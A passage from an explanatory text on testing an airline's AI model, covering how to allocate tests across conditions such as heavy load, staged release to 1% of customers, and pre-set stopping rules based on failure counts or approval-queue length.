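The second division reduces the margin of error on the expected cost to about an eighth. Testing in proportion to use would take about 65,000 tests to be equally precise. If a test under heavy load costs more than the others, the team should divide heavy load's share of the tests by the square root of the relative cost. For example, if it costs 100 times as much, heavy load would get a tenth as many tests relative to the other conditions.

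The formula requires failure rates, which the team is trying to learn. The team can start with a pilot of perhaps 50 tests in each condition and then use the formula to divide the remaining tests. If the pilot finds no failures in a condition, the formula assigns that condition no further tests, even though its true failure rate could be almost 6%. The team should therefore set a minimum number of tests for every condition, especially those where failures are severe.

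### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a small share of its users and expands access if the results are good. The early users make requests and create combinations of conditions that no tester thought of. If the airline gives its assistant to 1% of customers for two weeks, it will see about 1,000 real conversations, and any failure will affect few people.

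The airline can set a stopping rule in advance to avoid arguments over bad results later. Suppose it will halt the release if staff find four or more failures in the first 1,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the airline has a 2% chance of stopping by mistake. If the rate is 1%, it has a 99% chance of stopping, but at 0.3% it would stop only about a third of the time. The rule also depends on monitoring, since the airline may never hear about a misleading answer unless the customer complains.

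A small release is unlikely to reveal problems with heavy load. If storms close the airport four times a year at random, there is about an 86% chance that none will do so during a two-week stage. Even if one does and ten times as many customers write, the assistant will receive only a tenth of the traffic it would get on a quiet day after full release. Similarly, Waymo's confirmation requests worked well when it had far fewer cars.

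Determined attackers may also be missing from the first stage. Few of them will be among the 1% of customers with access, and those few may prefer to wait until a working method can earn them more. The airline would then expand access based on a test that included hardly any attacks.

Conditions as well as failures can trigger a stopping rule. The airline could stop the assistant from changing bookings whenever more than 75 requests are waiting for staff approval. In the earlier example, where the queue grows by five requests a minute, this rule would take effect after 15 minutes, when the wait is still under eight minutes. The team can test the rule by filling the queue on purpose, and should check what happens to customers who are halfway through a booking change. It should also repeat the overload test at the planned size before each expansion.
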